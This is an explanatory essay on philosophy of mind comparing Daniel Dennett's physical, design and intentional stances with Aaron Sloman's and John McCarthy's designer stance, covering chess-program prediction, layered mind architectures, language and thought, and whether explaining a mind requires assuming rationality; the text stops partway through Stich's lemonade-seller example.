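# Aaron Sloman's designer stance and Daniel Dennett's intentional and design stances

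## What are Dennett's three stances, and what do he and Sloman agree on?

In the philosophy of mind, a stance is a strategy for explaining or predicting what a system does. In 1971, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances: predicting a system's behavior from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have as a rational agent. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who moved into artificial intelligence, asks what sort of design could produce beliefs, desires and the rest of mental life. He calls this the designer stance, a phrase he credits to the AI researcher John McCarthy.

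Dennett published his first book, *Content and Consciousness*, in 1969 and developed his theory of belief in the essays of *Brainstorms* (1978) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Sloman wrote his 1962 doctoral thesis on how people discover necessary truths in mathematics, and turned to AI in late 1969. In the acknowledgements of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) recalls that his colleague Max Clowes pointed out that AI researchers were already doing what he was attempting in his philosophical papers, and doing it better. Sloman resisted for a while, then scrapped the drafts and learned to program. He went on to work on computer vision and on architectures, the ways a mind's mechanisms fit together and interact.

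### The chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained the stances by describing a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the player would need to know the physical state of this particular machine and the relevant laws of nature. The player could then trace the energy of each input through the circuits until the reply was printed. Dennett held that this would work in principle, although a computer has far too many critical variables for anyone to do it. People do take the physical stance towards a computer when it has broken down and the cause is easy to spot, such as when nobody plugged it in or it is full of flood water. They can predict a malfunction only from this stance, unless the makers planned the malfunction.

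From the design stance, the player can ignore what the machine is made of but must know how it is meant to work, including its program, which Dennett counted as the impermanent part of its design. The player can then work out the machine's designed response to any move by following the program's instructions step by step. A design in this sense divides a system into parts with functions, and the prediction holds only if every part does its job. The player chooses how finely to divide the machine, whether into strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches.

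Dennett (1981) made the same point with an alarm clock in *True Believers*. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring by glancing at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Predicting what it will do if it is filled with liquid helium requires going back to the physical stance.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. Dennett argued that a player's best hope was to work out the machine's best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and to expect that move. He called this the intentional stance. It assumes that the machine will function as designed and that the design is optimal, so the machine will pick the most rational move. "Rational" here means only optimal design relative to certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and constraints (the rules and the starting position). The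 prediction also depends on what information the machine has, which may include information about its opponent. If the machine has the information that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead and has a weakness for knight-bishop exchanges, its best move may differ from its best move against a master.

Dennett called such predictions precarious. The player may not know which goals and information to ascribe, these may not single out one best move, or the player may be too weak at chess to find it. Against a much stronger program, the player can therefore expect a good move but has little basis for predicting which one. A weakness in the design will also make the prediction wrong, and nobody can foresee that from the intentional stance, just as nobody can foresee a blown transistor from the design stance. Dennett valued the method because it worked often enough to be useful on programs that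 players had no other practical way to predict.

In what he called a small step, Dennett then described the machine's information as its beliefs and its goals as its desires. Storing information is not enough in the sense he needed, because the computer must be able to use it in choosing a move. Someone who owns an encyclopaedia in a language they cannot read has the information in one sense but cannot use it. Dennett did not claim in this paper that the machine really has beliefs. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who prefers to speak of information stores and goal specifications will make the same predictions. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can switch between them without inconsistency, taking the intentional stance when playing against the machine,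 the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

Most people use the intentional stance daily without having a name for it. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go towards the cheese, even if we have never studied maze experiments. When a prediction about a person fails, we first suppose that she did not know something or wanted something else, and we doubt her rationality last.

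### The steps of an intentional-stance prediction

Ten years after the chess example, Dennett set out the procedure in order:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out, on the same grounds, which desires it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

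Much depends on how the word "ought" is applied, and Dennett gave rules for applying it. For beliefs, the rule is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A person sitting in a room does not normally learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers there, although it would be easy to do so, because the ratio does not matter to them. The rule ascribes slightly too much, since people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs. A false belief requires a special history, which Dennett thought would consist mainly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool has the true beliefs that he seems to see one and that he is sitting in a bar less than a yard from the stool.

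To attribute desires to a system, one starts with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, then adds whatever the system believes to be the best means to its other ends. Speech lets one attribute much more specific desires. For example, nobody could attribute to a customer a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy without hearing him order. For rationality, one starts by assuming the ideal, that the system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, and then assumes less as the evidence requires.

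In the chess game, you would predict from the intentional stance that the computer will leave your knight alone, because it knows that taking the knight opens a line of play in which it loses a rook, and it does not want that.

Beliefs and desires ascribed in this way depend on one another, a circularity Dennett acknowledged in 1971. Something outside the circle has to constrain the ascriptions. In chess, the rules and the aim of the game do this. For living things, Dennett looked to natural selection. If we found creatures quite unlike us on a distant planet where natural selection had been at work, they would respond to at least the more common events around them in ways that helped them survive and propagate. Once we knew what endangered and sustained them, we could estimate their goals and the information they needed, and from these predict their behaviour, even if they sensed their surroundings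 by radar. Dennett admitted that the assumption of optimal design rests here on faith in natural selection.

### The common ground

Sloman (1998), in *The evolution of what?*, described his approach as combining the standpoints of philosopher, biologist and engineer. The description fits Dennett nearly as well. Dennett's *Brainstorms* and Sloman's *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* both date from 1978, and Harvester Press published both in a cognitive science series whose general editor was Margaret Boden.

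Both men regarded AI as a way of doing philosophy. Sloman observed that many old philosophical problems concern processes, such as how experience can support beliefs about physical objects, how motives generate decisions, and how a one-dimensional string of words can describe a three-dimensional scene. Philosophers had little besides common sense, logic and physics for thinking about processes, and he thought programming supplied the missing concepts. Dennett wrote in his 1988 essay *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* that AI "is, in large measure, philosophy". He saw one of its defining questions as how a physical thing can extract knowledge from perception and use it to guide successful action.

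Sloman and Dennett also both preferred a program to an argument on paper because a program can visibly fail. The computer, Sloman remarked, "unlike academic colleagues, is not convinced by fine prose". Dennett described most AI projects as thought experiments with the added discipline that the model has to run. Its author must therefore replace some of the vagueness with detail, and the result often disappoints the author, which a philosopher's own thought experiment hardly ever does. His best example of what philosophy had gained was the frame problem, which he described as getting the right piece of knowledge to the right place in time to act on it. Plato came close to it when he compared knowledge to birds in an aviary, since a man may own the birds without having the one he wants in his hand. Dennett thought that no philosopher had recognised this as a deep problem until AI researchers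 ran into it.

Hilary Putnam, writing in the same issue of the journal *Daedalus*, objected that AI is a branch of engineering and had solved none of the philosophical problems it touched. Dennett conceded that AI had not yet solved any of these problems, but he gave the objection little weight because AI had worked on them for a quarter of a century and philosophy for two thousand years. He answered the engineering objection by arguing that Hobbes, Leibniz and Kant had asked much the same questions about what mental machinery could do, with fewer constraints on their answers. That seems a good reply to the claim that AI cannot be philosophy, but it does little to show that programs had taught anyone much about the mind by 1988.

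Sloman was less cautious, predicting in 1978 that within a few years any philosopher unfamiliar with the main developments in AI could fairly be accused of professional incompetence. A decade later, Dennett reported that philosophers in general had still shown little enthusiasm for AI.

Dennett and Sloman also agree that there can be design without a designer. Dennett recalled a debate at Tufts University in March 1978 in which the linguist Noam Chomsky allowed that human thinking might turn out to depend on hundreds or thousands of jerry-built devices. Chomsky said that would be a shame, because psychology would then not be interesting. He was interested only in a psychology with a few deep laws, like physics, or one with no laws at all. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, answered from the audience that psychology could turn out to be like engineering. Dennett sided with Minsky. He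 wrote that natural selection is a tinker, and that we should expect the mind to be a gadget with elegant solutions in some places and crude fixes in others. He thought we could study such a gadget only by reverse engineering. This picture of evolution's work is less flattering than the optimal design he described in his 1971 paper.

Sloman also treated minds as products of evolution that can be studied as an engineer would study them. He conjectured that reactive mechanisms evolved very early and that deliberative mechanisms came later, in response to pressures on information-processing resources. He also proposed mechanisms he called meta-management, which let a system inspect, evaluate and change its own internal processes. He hoped for a general theory of "design space" (the range of possible designs) and "niche space" (the range of requirements that designs may meet), and for laws governing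 the paths evolution can take through both. He offered these layers as conjectures, and Dennett's gadget is likewise something he expects research to find.

Dennett and Sloman both thought that a mind needs only a physical system with the right organisation. Dennett's chess computer is purely physical, and its opponent can take the intentional stance towards it without asking what it is made of or where it came from. In his 1988 essay, Dennett complained that John Searle had made the mind mysterious by claiming that the brain has important causal powers that come from some unspecified feature of its biochemistry.

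Sloman reached his position by considering virtual machines. Given a suitable compiler or interpreter and enough storage, a program written for one computer will run on another with quite different components, though perhaps at a different speed. If the mind is a computational process that uses the brain as its computer, the brain's physical make-up does not determine which mental processes run on it. Sloman concluded that one can be a materialist without reducing psychology to physiology. He added that one could freeze the state of such a process, send it by radio to a distant planet and restart it there, which would be a resurrection without a god. These conclusions depend on the assumption that the mind is a computational process. Sloman supported it with sketches of mechanisms for perception, planning and learning about numbers, but neither he nor Dennett had an artificial mind to offer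 as evidence.

Both men were also impatient with the question of whether machines can really think. In 1978 Sloman declined to go through the published arguments about it because he thought it was ultimately an ethical question about how we should treat robots. In 1998 he proposed temporarily setting aside the question of which animals or machines are conscious, and first asking which architectures are possible and what states each could support.

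### Chronology of the exchange

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1971 | Dennett publishes *Intentional Systems*. Sloman presents a paper on forms of representation at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. |
| 1978 | *Brainstorms* and *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* appear. |
| 1987 | Dennett publishes *The Intentional Stance*. |
| 1988 | The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* prints a symposium on the book, with a summary by Dennett, some twenty commentaries and his reply. Sloman's commentary bears the title "Why philosophers should be designers". |
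| 1994 | Sloman takes up the discussion again in a further paper. |
| 1998 | Sloman deposits *The evolution of what?* in an online archive as an unpublished preprint. |
| 2001–2019 | Sloman puts his 1978 book online and revises it, adding a note that contrasts his designer stance with Dennett's intentional stance. |

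## How does the designer stance differ from Dennett's design stance?

Someone who takes Dennett's design stance towards an alarm clock wants to know what it will do, while someone who takes the designer stance has to work out how to make a clock, or a mind. Sloman, who credits the phrase "designer stance" to McCarthy, drew a similar contrast in slides last updated in 2014. He said that Dennett's stance is mainly for understanding systems that already exist, whereas the designer stance requires people to build a system, test it and debug it.

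In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) wrote that AI takes "what we may call the designer stance" towards knowledge, belief and consciousness. AI researchers ask which kinds of knowledge and belief a computer system needs to behave intelligently and how to build them in, whereas philosophers have generally asked what knowledge and belief are. McCarthy described the designer stance as akin to Dennett's design stance "but not the same", because Dennett's involves looking at an existing artefact or organism in terms of the job it was made for or evolved to do. McCarthy's definition is weaker than Sloman's because it requires only that we consider how to design something. Elsewhere in the essay, McCarthy does mention debugging as an ordinary part of the work, for example when a robot policeman believes that a car doing 75 mph is doing 20.

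Dennett's chess player ascribes to the machine whatever beliefs help to predict its next move, but a designer has to decide which beliefs the machine needs and build them in. McCarthy noted that Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not express the fact that it was a chess program that considered many more irrelevant moves than a human does. Its designers saw no need for this, and an opponent would not have to consider it to predict Deep Blue's moves. McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to very simple things, and allowed a thermostat two possible beliefs, that the room is too hot and that it is too cold. He wanted AI to start with systems this limited and build up.

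The idea of the designer stance came before its name. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, credited Dennett with the design stance, said he would take it further, and kept Dennett's term throughout. But he proposed to do a designer's work, deciding what range of mental states would be useful and then working out how to realise them as data structures in a machine.

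Sloman's usage is looser still. He often writes "design-based approach" for the wider idea, and when he writes "design stance", he usually means the designer stance. In a section of *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* called "Adopting the Design Stance", Sloman (2010) cites Dennett for the term, but then describes specifying designs for animals and robots and defining mental states by what can happen when those designs are running. Dennett's chess player never does this. Sloman compared the approach to operating systems, where the kinds of deadlock that can occur depend on how the system works.

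The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because Dennett also meant the design stance to be used for redesigning the chess machine, and he favoured reverse engineering the mind. However, he did not say that understanding something requires building it.

### An ambiguity in Dennett's version

Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, argued that Dennett used one name for two stances. Dennett insisted that a designer's intentions do not determine what an artefact is for, since someone may buy an old flat-iron as a doorstop or use a mainframe computer as a boat anchor. Yet his account of the chess machine seems to rely on knowing how its programmers designed it. He also treated "Mother Nature" as the designer of organisms and described reverse engineering as reconstructing the original engineers' reasons.

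Vermaas and colleagues therefore split the design stance in two. In the *teleological design stance*, the observer treats a thing as having a purpose and parts with functions, and assumes nothing about where these came from. In the *intentional designer stance*, the observer also assumes that a rational agent gave the thing its purpose and functions, and takes Dennett's intentional stance towards that agent.

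They argued that people need to reason both about what an object can do and about what its makers intended. After an explosion in a gas tank, an engineer may report that a light switch functioned as a detonator without supposing that anybody meant it to. But certain Babylonian jars contain iron and copper and could have worked as batteries, and someone who reasons only from what the jars would be good for will conclude that they supplied electricity. The rival hypothesis is that the jars held sacred scrolls, and that their makers used iron and copper because they believed the metals protected the scrolls from divine terror.

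The term "intentional designer stance" is unfortunately close to McCarthy's phrase but means something different. It still involves interpreting an existing object, as when an archaeologist reconstructs a potter's reasons from a jar. Sloman's work on animals needs no designer with reasons, so it is closer to the teleological version, but Sloman also asks what other designs could have done the same job.

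Vermaas and colleagues conceded that their proposal to split the stance does not answer an objection that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raised in 1987. She objected that predictions from design assume that nothing is malfunctioning. If malfunction depends on what designers or users intended, the design stance collapses into the intentional stance, even for organisms that nobody designed. If malfunction is a plain fact about organisms and artefacts alike, the design stance tends to collapse into the physical stance. Sloman's approach suggests a possible answer: an eye malfunctions when it fails to meet a requirement that the animal's way of life imposes, although someone must then establish which requirements the animal really faces.

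### Sloman's method

Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, described theorising, designing, implementing and experimenting as a cycle. Drawn together from his papers, the steps are:

1. State the requirements, meaning what the system must be able to do, in what surroundings and within what limits.
2. Propose an architecture that might meet them.
3. Work out which states and processes that architecture can support.
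4. Build a working version and test it.
5. Compare it with nearby designs, and see what each change gains or loses.
6. Define mental concepts in terms of what the designs can do, then start again.

Some requirements for a human-like agent are external, such as finding food, avoiding predators and making tools. Others are internal, such as generating motives, choosing between them, detecting inconsistencies and monitoring a plan as it unfolds. Sloman warned that behaviour, introspection and neurophysiology give no direct insight into most of the internal tasks, so the initial list of requirements can only be hunches.

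Each such set of requirements is a niche, a point in what Sloman called niche space, and several designs can usually satisfy it. He expected comparisons between these designs to show their trade-offs, not to identify one right design. He thought the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, covers only a tiny part of niche space. A machine could pass it and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely.

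Niche space and design space both have gaps. Processing speed can increase smoothly, but adding a mechanism that can build structures nested to any depth is a jump. Some design changes can happen within one life, as when a tadpole becomes a frog or an infant becomes a physicist. Others take many generations or major re-engineering, and Sloman suspected that no treatment of a frog's egg would turn it into a giraffe. Niches change too, because every species is part of other species' environments.

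Sloman put the architecture before the details because most AI research dealt with single components, such as vision or planning, and left open how they would work together. He favoured what a group at Carnegie Mellon University called a "broad and shallow" approach, which includes many capacities and models each crudely at first. His group at Birmingham wrote a software toolkit, Sim_agent, for such experiments. He admitted that the implementations lagged far behind the speculation. This is a serious limitation, because the fourth step is what should distinguish the method from ordinary philosophical theorising.

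The sixth step matters most to philosophers, and introspection is a good example of it. Sloman pointed out in 2010 that a program which checks whether two registers hold the same value is using information about its own internal state. By that standard nearly every program introspects, which is not what people mean by the word. Sloman noted that such a program uses the information once and loses it, and that the information concerns only a tiny detail. To notice that it is getting no closer to solving a problem, a system would have to summarise many details in general terms, store the summary and compare it with others, while still working on the problem. So he reserved "non-trivial introspection" for architectures in which self-observing subsystems run alongside the rest and keep lasting records of the system's higher-level states. Someone who consulted only the ordinary meaning of the word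 would probably not have reached this definition.

### A fly, a chimpanzee and a person

Sloman used the same method to divide the mind's architecture into three layers. The simplest is reactive. For example, a fly escapes a swooping hand because what it detects triggers take-off. In a reactive mechanism, every response occurs as soon as its trigger does, unless another reactive mechanism blocks it. The mechanism may be a neural network, a set of condition-action rules or a fixed circuit. Many such responses can run in parallel, and training can extend them. But a purely reactive system cannot represent several possible actions, evaluate them and choose one before performing any of them. This inflexibility does no harm if the system suits its niche. Sloman thought that insects may be purely reactive, and perhaps also deer, which can run with the herd soon after birth.

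A chimpanzee trying to reach a banana may also need a deliberative layer. If the banana is too far away, it helps to consider using a stick or a box before moving. The animal then needs mechanisms that can represent situations that do not yet exist, compare them and store the results. Sloman used the term "proto-deliberative" for intermediate cases, where a system selects between competing responses by some simple means without constructing such representations.

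A person can also notice how things look, and at an eye test can report that the letters are blurred or that she cannot tell two coloured patches apart. The chimpanzee needs to know where the banana is, but it has no obvious need to consider how the banana looks from where it is sitting. Sloman assigned the ability to notice how things look to the third layer, meta-management. This layer would also let a person notice that she keeps repeating the same steps on a problem and try another approach.

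From the intentional stance, we would explain a fly and a chimpanzee in the same way, by saying that one wants to escape and the other wants to eat. This works well enough until conditions change. A fly may keep flying at a window pane, while a chimpanzee whose path is blocked may look for another route. Dennett would switch to the design stance when predictions based on the animal's desires fail. Sloman wanted to know the animal's architecture from the start, because it determines which beliefs and desires the animal can have.

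### Does thought depend on public language?

Dennett and Sloman disagree about how much of our thinking requires a shared language. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett sorted creatures by how they find good actions. Darwinian creatures have fixed responses shaped by natural selection. Skinnerian creatures try various actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model, so a bad idea can fail without killing them. Gregorian creatures also borrow thinking tools from their culture, most importantly words.

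Dennett thought that words make such a difference that it may be a mistake to use "mind" both for creatures that have them and for creatures that do not. A polar bear copes with snow in many ways that a lion cannot, so in one sense it has a concept of snow. But Dennett held that the bear cannot consider snow in general without language, and that our kind of thinking could emerge only after talking did.

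Sloman starts with what a speaker must be able to do. People constantly produce sentences they have never heard before. To do this, a speaker needs an internal representation of what she wants to convey, with its parts in the right relations, that can guide the choice and order of her words. The listener has to build a similar structure from the sounds. A child needs some way of representing things before it learns its first word, or the word would have nothing to attach to. Planning has similar requirements. A chimpanzee that is going to fetch a box, put it under the banana and climb on it has to represent those steps in order and be able to combine them differently next time. Sloman concluded that structured internal representations came before public language and made it possible.

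McCarthy reached a similar view in 1990 by asking what language does that other behaviour does not. A surgeon and a nurse who have often worked together can do most of their job in silence. The surgeon says "scalpel" only because the nurse may not know which instrument he needs or exactly when. McCarthy considered the single word complete, not short for a sentence, and he defined language as a means of affecting other people's mental states. On this account, the nurse must have mental states for the word to affect.

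Dennett had a reply to the argument about sentences. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he suggested that many word-producing processes compete and that the content takes shape along with the sentence, rather than the speaker starting with a finished message and translating it into words. If so, whatever produces a new sentence may be much less structured than the sentence. But the competing processes must still put one clause inside another, and saying that they compete does not explain how. The reply also does not apply to the chimpanzee's plan, which involves no words.

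Dennett can accept much of what Sloman says about plans, because Dennett's Popperian creatures already have an inner model in which to try things out. But the two disagree over whether a creature without words can think about its own representations, as we do when we consider snow in general. In Sloman's terms, this is close to asking whether meta-management can develop without language.

If animals or infants solved new multi-step problems at the first attempt, and neither instinct nor past rewards could explain it, this would support Sloman's view of plans. Adults who lose their language through brain damage provide another test. If they can still plan and calculate, they do not need language to do so now, although they may have needed it to acquire these abilities. People who grew up without any language would provide better evidence about whether language is needed to acquire them.

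A designer could also take an architecture that plans without words, give it a shared vocabulary and change nothing else. If it then began to reason about kinds of things and about its own reasoning, Dennett would be right about how much words add. As things stand, Sloman has a good argument against the view that structured thought began with speech, but that argument does not show that thought without words could do everything human thought does.

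### Is AI intelligent?

Luc Beaudoin, who did his doctorate under Sloman, has applied the approach to current AI. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* (2026), he argues that we can't usefully answer whether AI is intelligent until we specify the system and a theory of intelligence. He would ask instead whether a system can generate its own top-level goals or only derive subgoals from goals others supply, whether it can interrupt one activity for something more urgent, and whether it can monitor and change its own reasoning.

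Beaudoin considers a household robot that stops vacuuming to call for medical help when its owner collapses. He counts calling for help as a new top-level goal, since it does nothing for the vacuuming. One could object that the robot's makers must have given it a standing goal of protecting its owner, and that calling for help is a subgoal of that. We would have to look at the robot's architecture to decide.

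In *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, Beaudoin compares four ways of thinking about intelligence: as something a system has or lacks, as a quantity, as a profile of abilities, and as a property of an architecture. He prefers the last because two systems can do equally well on a planning task for different reasons. One may construct several possible futures and compare them, while the other relies on statistical regularities it has learned. He still finds test scores useful, but as evidence about the architecture.

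### Possible designs and actual brains

David Hume divided knowledge into relations between ideas, which we can discover just by thinking, and matters of fact, which we learn from experience. Catherine Legg, in *Engineering Philosophy*, a commentary on Sloman's 2010 paper, argued that exploring a design space fits neither category. Her example was designing an ideal coffee-maker. Thinking alone is not enough, because we have to build some coffee-makers and make coffee with them. But we also do more than collect data, because we chart how water temperature, fineness of grind and the heat conduction of the parts necessarily affect the drink. We also end up with concepts we could not have anticipated, such as espresso and crema.

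Legg was more doubtful about a test that Sloman proposed for theories of the mind. Sloman wanted a single design for a robot that could study philosophy and become convinced either that qualia exist or that talk of qualia is nonsense. He hoped that such a design would expose the errors on both sides. Legg asked whether philosophers' disagreements come from the design of their minds rather than from accidents such as where they went to graduate school. Sloman's test allows for such accidents, since the same robot can end up on either side. But if accidents explain most of the disagreement, we may learn little from the design about who is right.

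A more general objection to the method is that, while we can judge a coffee-maker by its coffee alone, a working model of the mind may achieve human results in a way that the brain does not. Sloman's own claim that many designs can fill one niche makes this likely. A single working design is enough to refute the claim that no mechanism could do the job, but it does not show that our minds use the same mechanism.

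Sloman acknowledged in 1996 that it may be very hard to tell whether a model corresponds to a real organism, especially when the correspondence is abstract and the two differ in construction and behaviour. A model may also work without explaining anything. He noted that researchers who evolve neural networks to control robots sometimes get networks that work but that nobody can understand.

Sloman's answer in 2010 was that researchers should assemble the known facts about what humans and other animals can do, including infants and people with brain damage, and show how all these abilities could coexist in a working system. They should then devise whatever tests they can to choose between rival models. This would rule out some models, since one that matches healthy adults may break down in quite different ways from a damaged brain. But several may remain, and only evidence from inside the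 brain could distinguish between them.

McCarthy had accepted a similar risk in 1990, when he argued that theories of language must postulate mental states that nobody can yet observe. He granted that this makes mistakes more likely and added, "That's just too bad; we have to do it." One of his reasons was that biology has advanced whenever researchers managed to observe the inside of a system they previously had to treat as a black box. This is as good a reason to check the postulated states against the brain as it is to postulate them.

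## Must we assume that a mind is rational in order to explain it?

A player who takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer assumes that it will make the most rational move. Sloman thought that a good enough account of a mind's design would make this kind of assumption unnecessary. His argument in *The evolution of what?* has four steps:

1. The intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires to a system on the assumption that the system is rational.
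2. What makes a state a belief or a desire is its causal role in an architecture, meaning what produces it and what it affects.
3. The same architecture can produce both rational and irrational processes.
4. A rich enough account of the design can therefore explain both, in terms of beliefs and desires, without presuming rationality. The intentional stance is then redundant.

Dennett accepted the first step, and the third is hard to deny. A program that normally plans a good route may choose a bad one if it has to stop searching early, although the same mechanisms produce both routes. The dispute is over whether causal roles are enough to identify beliefs and desires, and over what "redundant" means.

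### How Sloman reached the argument

Sloman had earlier worried that behaviour is weak evidence of a mind. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), he considered Dennett's view that we may take the intentional stance towards any machine if doing so makes its behaviour easier to predict. Searle had objected that behaviour is not enough, and imagined himself carrying out a program that answers questions in Chinese, a language he does not understand. Sloman rejected most of Searle's conclusions but agreed that it matters how a system produces its behaviour.

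Sloman illustrated this with a huge lookup table. Suppose a programmer anticipates every question in a test and stores an answer to each. The machine passes, but it may fail on any question the programmer did not foresee. No finite set of tests can establish that a machine would pass a wider range of tests. Sloman considered the table's unreliability deeper than that of Searle's human interpreter, who might merely get tired or bored. He concluded that taking the intentional stance on the basis of behaviour alone is risky, and that Dennett's own design stance better justifies ascribing understanding.

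*Précis of The Intentional Stance*, Dennett's summary for the 1988 symposium, counts anything whose performance we can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". The lookup table would therefore qualify for as long as the predictions held. But nobody could build one for an open-ended conversation. Even with only a hundred possible questions at each turn, a table covering twenty turns would need about 10<sup>40</sup> entries. A machine that copes with long, unscripted questioning is therefore almost certainly not a lookup table. The general worry remains, because less rigid programs can also do well on a set of tests and then fail outside it. Sloman found this "painfully evident" in the AI programs of 1985.

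The same paper contains an early version of step 2. In the simplest case, a symbol refers to an object, for a particular machine, if it makes the machine's activities involve that object. A symbol means that something is the case if, in certain contexts, it makes the machine do certain things only when that thing is the case. How the machine uses a symbol also determines whether it works as an assertion, a question or an instruction. The machine might store "the door is shut" as a fact, look it up to answer a question, or pass it to a planner as something to bring about. So a belief and a desire can have the same content but play different roles in the machine.

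These definitions don't require the machine to be rational overall. Sloman's list of typical conditions for using symbols with understanding includes the ability to notice that two stored descriptions are inconsistent and to find out which to reject, but a machine might satisfy some of the conditions and not others. Dennett starts by assuming that a system never contradicts itself, whereas Sloman treats detecting contradictions as a job that some mechanism has to do, and may do badly.

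Sloman thought that a machine would need much more to understand as we do, because what we understand matters to us. It would need mechanisms that generate motives, compare them, and change how motives are generated and compared. If its desires grew out of years of experience, it would be hard to maintain that they were only the programmer's. Without all this, a machine could still understand well enough to be a slavish servant, but he would not have trusted it to run a large company or look after children.

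After his 1988 commentary on Dennett, Sloman described a mind as a control system that modifies itself in *Semantics in an Intelligent Control System* (1994). He looked to a theory of possible architectures to explain the causal roles of beliefs, desires and intentions. By 1998 he was using such roles to argue against the assumption of rationality.

However, causal roles alone cannot easily account for mistakes. Suppose a state in a mouse means that a cat is nearby because it makes the mouse freeze only when a cat is nearby. If the mouse freezes at a fur hat, the state no longer fits the definition, so it did not mean "cat" and the mouse made no mistake. The phrase "in certain contexts" allows Sloman to exclude the hat, but he then needs a way to decide which contexts count. The obvious choice is the contexts in which the state does what it is for, but this brings back a standard for how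 the mouse ought to work, although a much weaker one than rationality.

### Insects

Sloman thought that rationality might be irrelevant to insects, even though they have primitive states that resemble beliefs. The state that triggers take-off in a fly carries information about the fly's surroundings and can be wrong, as when a passing shadow sets it off. But a purely reactive fly does no reasoning that anyone could judge good or bad.

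By "rational" Dennett meant only optimally designed for certain goals. A fly that dodges a hand is well designed for staying alive, so it can count as rational without reasoning. Part of his disagreement with Sloman is therefore about what the word means. Dennett uses it to describe how well behaviour serves a creature's interests, while Sloman seems to use it to describe the processes that select the behaviour.

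The choice of approach makes more difference when an insect does something useless. Dennett liked to discuss a digger wasp, *Sphex*, which drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, checks inside and then pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the version Dennett quoted, it did so forty times. A rational agent would have known after the first check that the burrow was safe. Dennett treated the wasp's behaviour as a fixed routine that merely looks thoughtful, which is an explanation from its design. (The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described such experiments in the nineteenth century, also found wasps that stopped checking after two or three rounds, so the insect may be less rigid than the story suggests.)

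### Why Dennett assumes rationality

Dennett's reply to the symposium's commentators was *Science, Philosophy, and Interpretation* (1988), but his main reasons for assuming rationality date from 1971.

One reason was complexity, since even the designers of the best chess programs could not predict the programs' moves from the design stance. If designers with a complete account of the design still need the intentional stance, it is hard to see how that stance could be redundant.

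Sloman does not need to follow every instruction, though, because a description of an architecture is much coarser than a program. Suppose you know that a chess program looks exactly six moves ahead. You can set a trap that closes on the seventh move and expect the program to fall into it, without repeating any of its calculations. From the intentional stance, you would expect a strong player to avoid the trap. Dennett can add the six-move limit to his description once he knows about it, but the assumption of rationality would not have revealed it. For most of the game, the best way to predict the machine's play would still be to look for its best move. The argument from complexity therefore shows that the intentional stance remains useful for prediction, even to someone who knows the whole design, but not that we need the stance to explain why the machine plays as it does.

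Dennett's other reason was that ascribing beliefs is pointless unless we assume some rationality. Suppose we say that a woman believes it is raining, wants to stay dry and knows that her umbrella is by the door. We can predict that she will take the umbrella only if we assume that she puts these things together. Dennett argued that unless we assume a system believes what follows from its beliefs, we cannot rule out that it will do something utterly stupid in spite of them, so ascribing those beliefs does not help us predict anything. And if the woman always dressed for sunshine and was surprised to get wet, we would have no reason to say that she believed it was raining.

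This is a good argument, and it bears directly on Sloman's second step. A state is a belief about rain partly because it leads to actions that make sense if it is raining. A designer who labels a component of a mind "beliefs" has to justify the label by showing that the component's contents affect the rest of the system in roughly this way. But the argument shows only that the woman has to act sensibly often enough for us to tell what she believes. She does not have to see all the consequences of her beliefs, and Dennett himself treated that ideal as only a starting point.

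Dennett also did not think that the assumption explains intelligence. In 1971 he called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it presupposes rationality and so cannot account for it. If a psychologist says that a mouse took the sensible path, we still have to study the mouse's design to find out what makes it choose sensible paths. Dennett and Sloman therefore agree that a finished explanation of a mind cannot rest on the assumption that it is rational, but they disagree about whether we need the assumption to say what the mind believes and wants.

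### Stich's lemonade seller

The philosopher Stephen Stich criticised Dennett's idealised rationality in 1981, on grounds close to Sloman's. Nearly everyone holds some inconsistent beliefs and makes some bad inferences, and we describe people this way in everyday life. The intentional stance cannot describe such people if it requires full rationality. If it requires less, Dennett must say how much less, and appealing to an ideal is no longer enough.

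One of Stich's examples is a boy selling lemonade at twelve cents a glass. A customer hands him a quarter, and the boy gives back eleven cents instead of thirteen. We would naturally say that he has made a mistake, and several false beliefs could explain it. Perhaps he thinks that a quarter is worth 23 cents, that 12 from 25 leaves 11, or that the coins in his hand add up to 13 cents.

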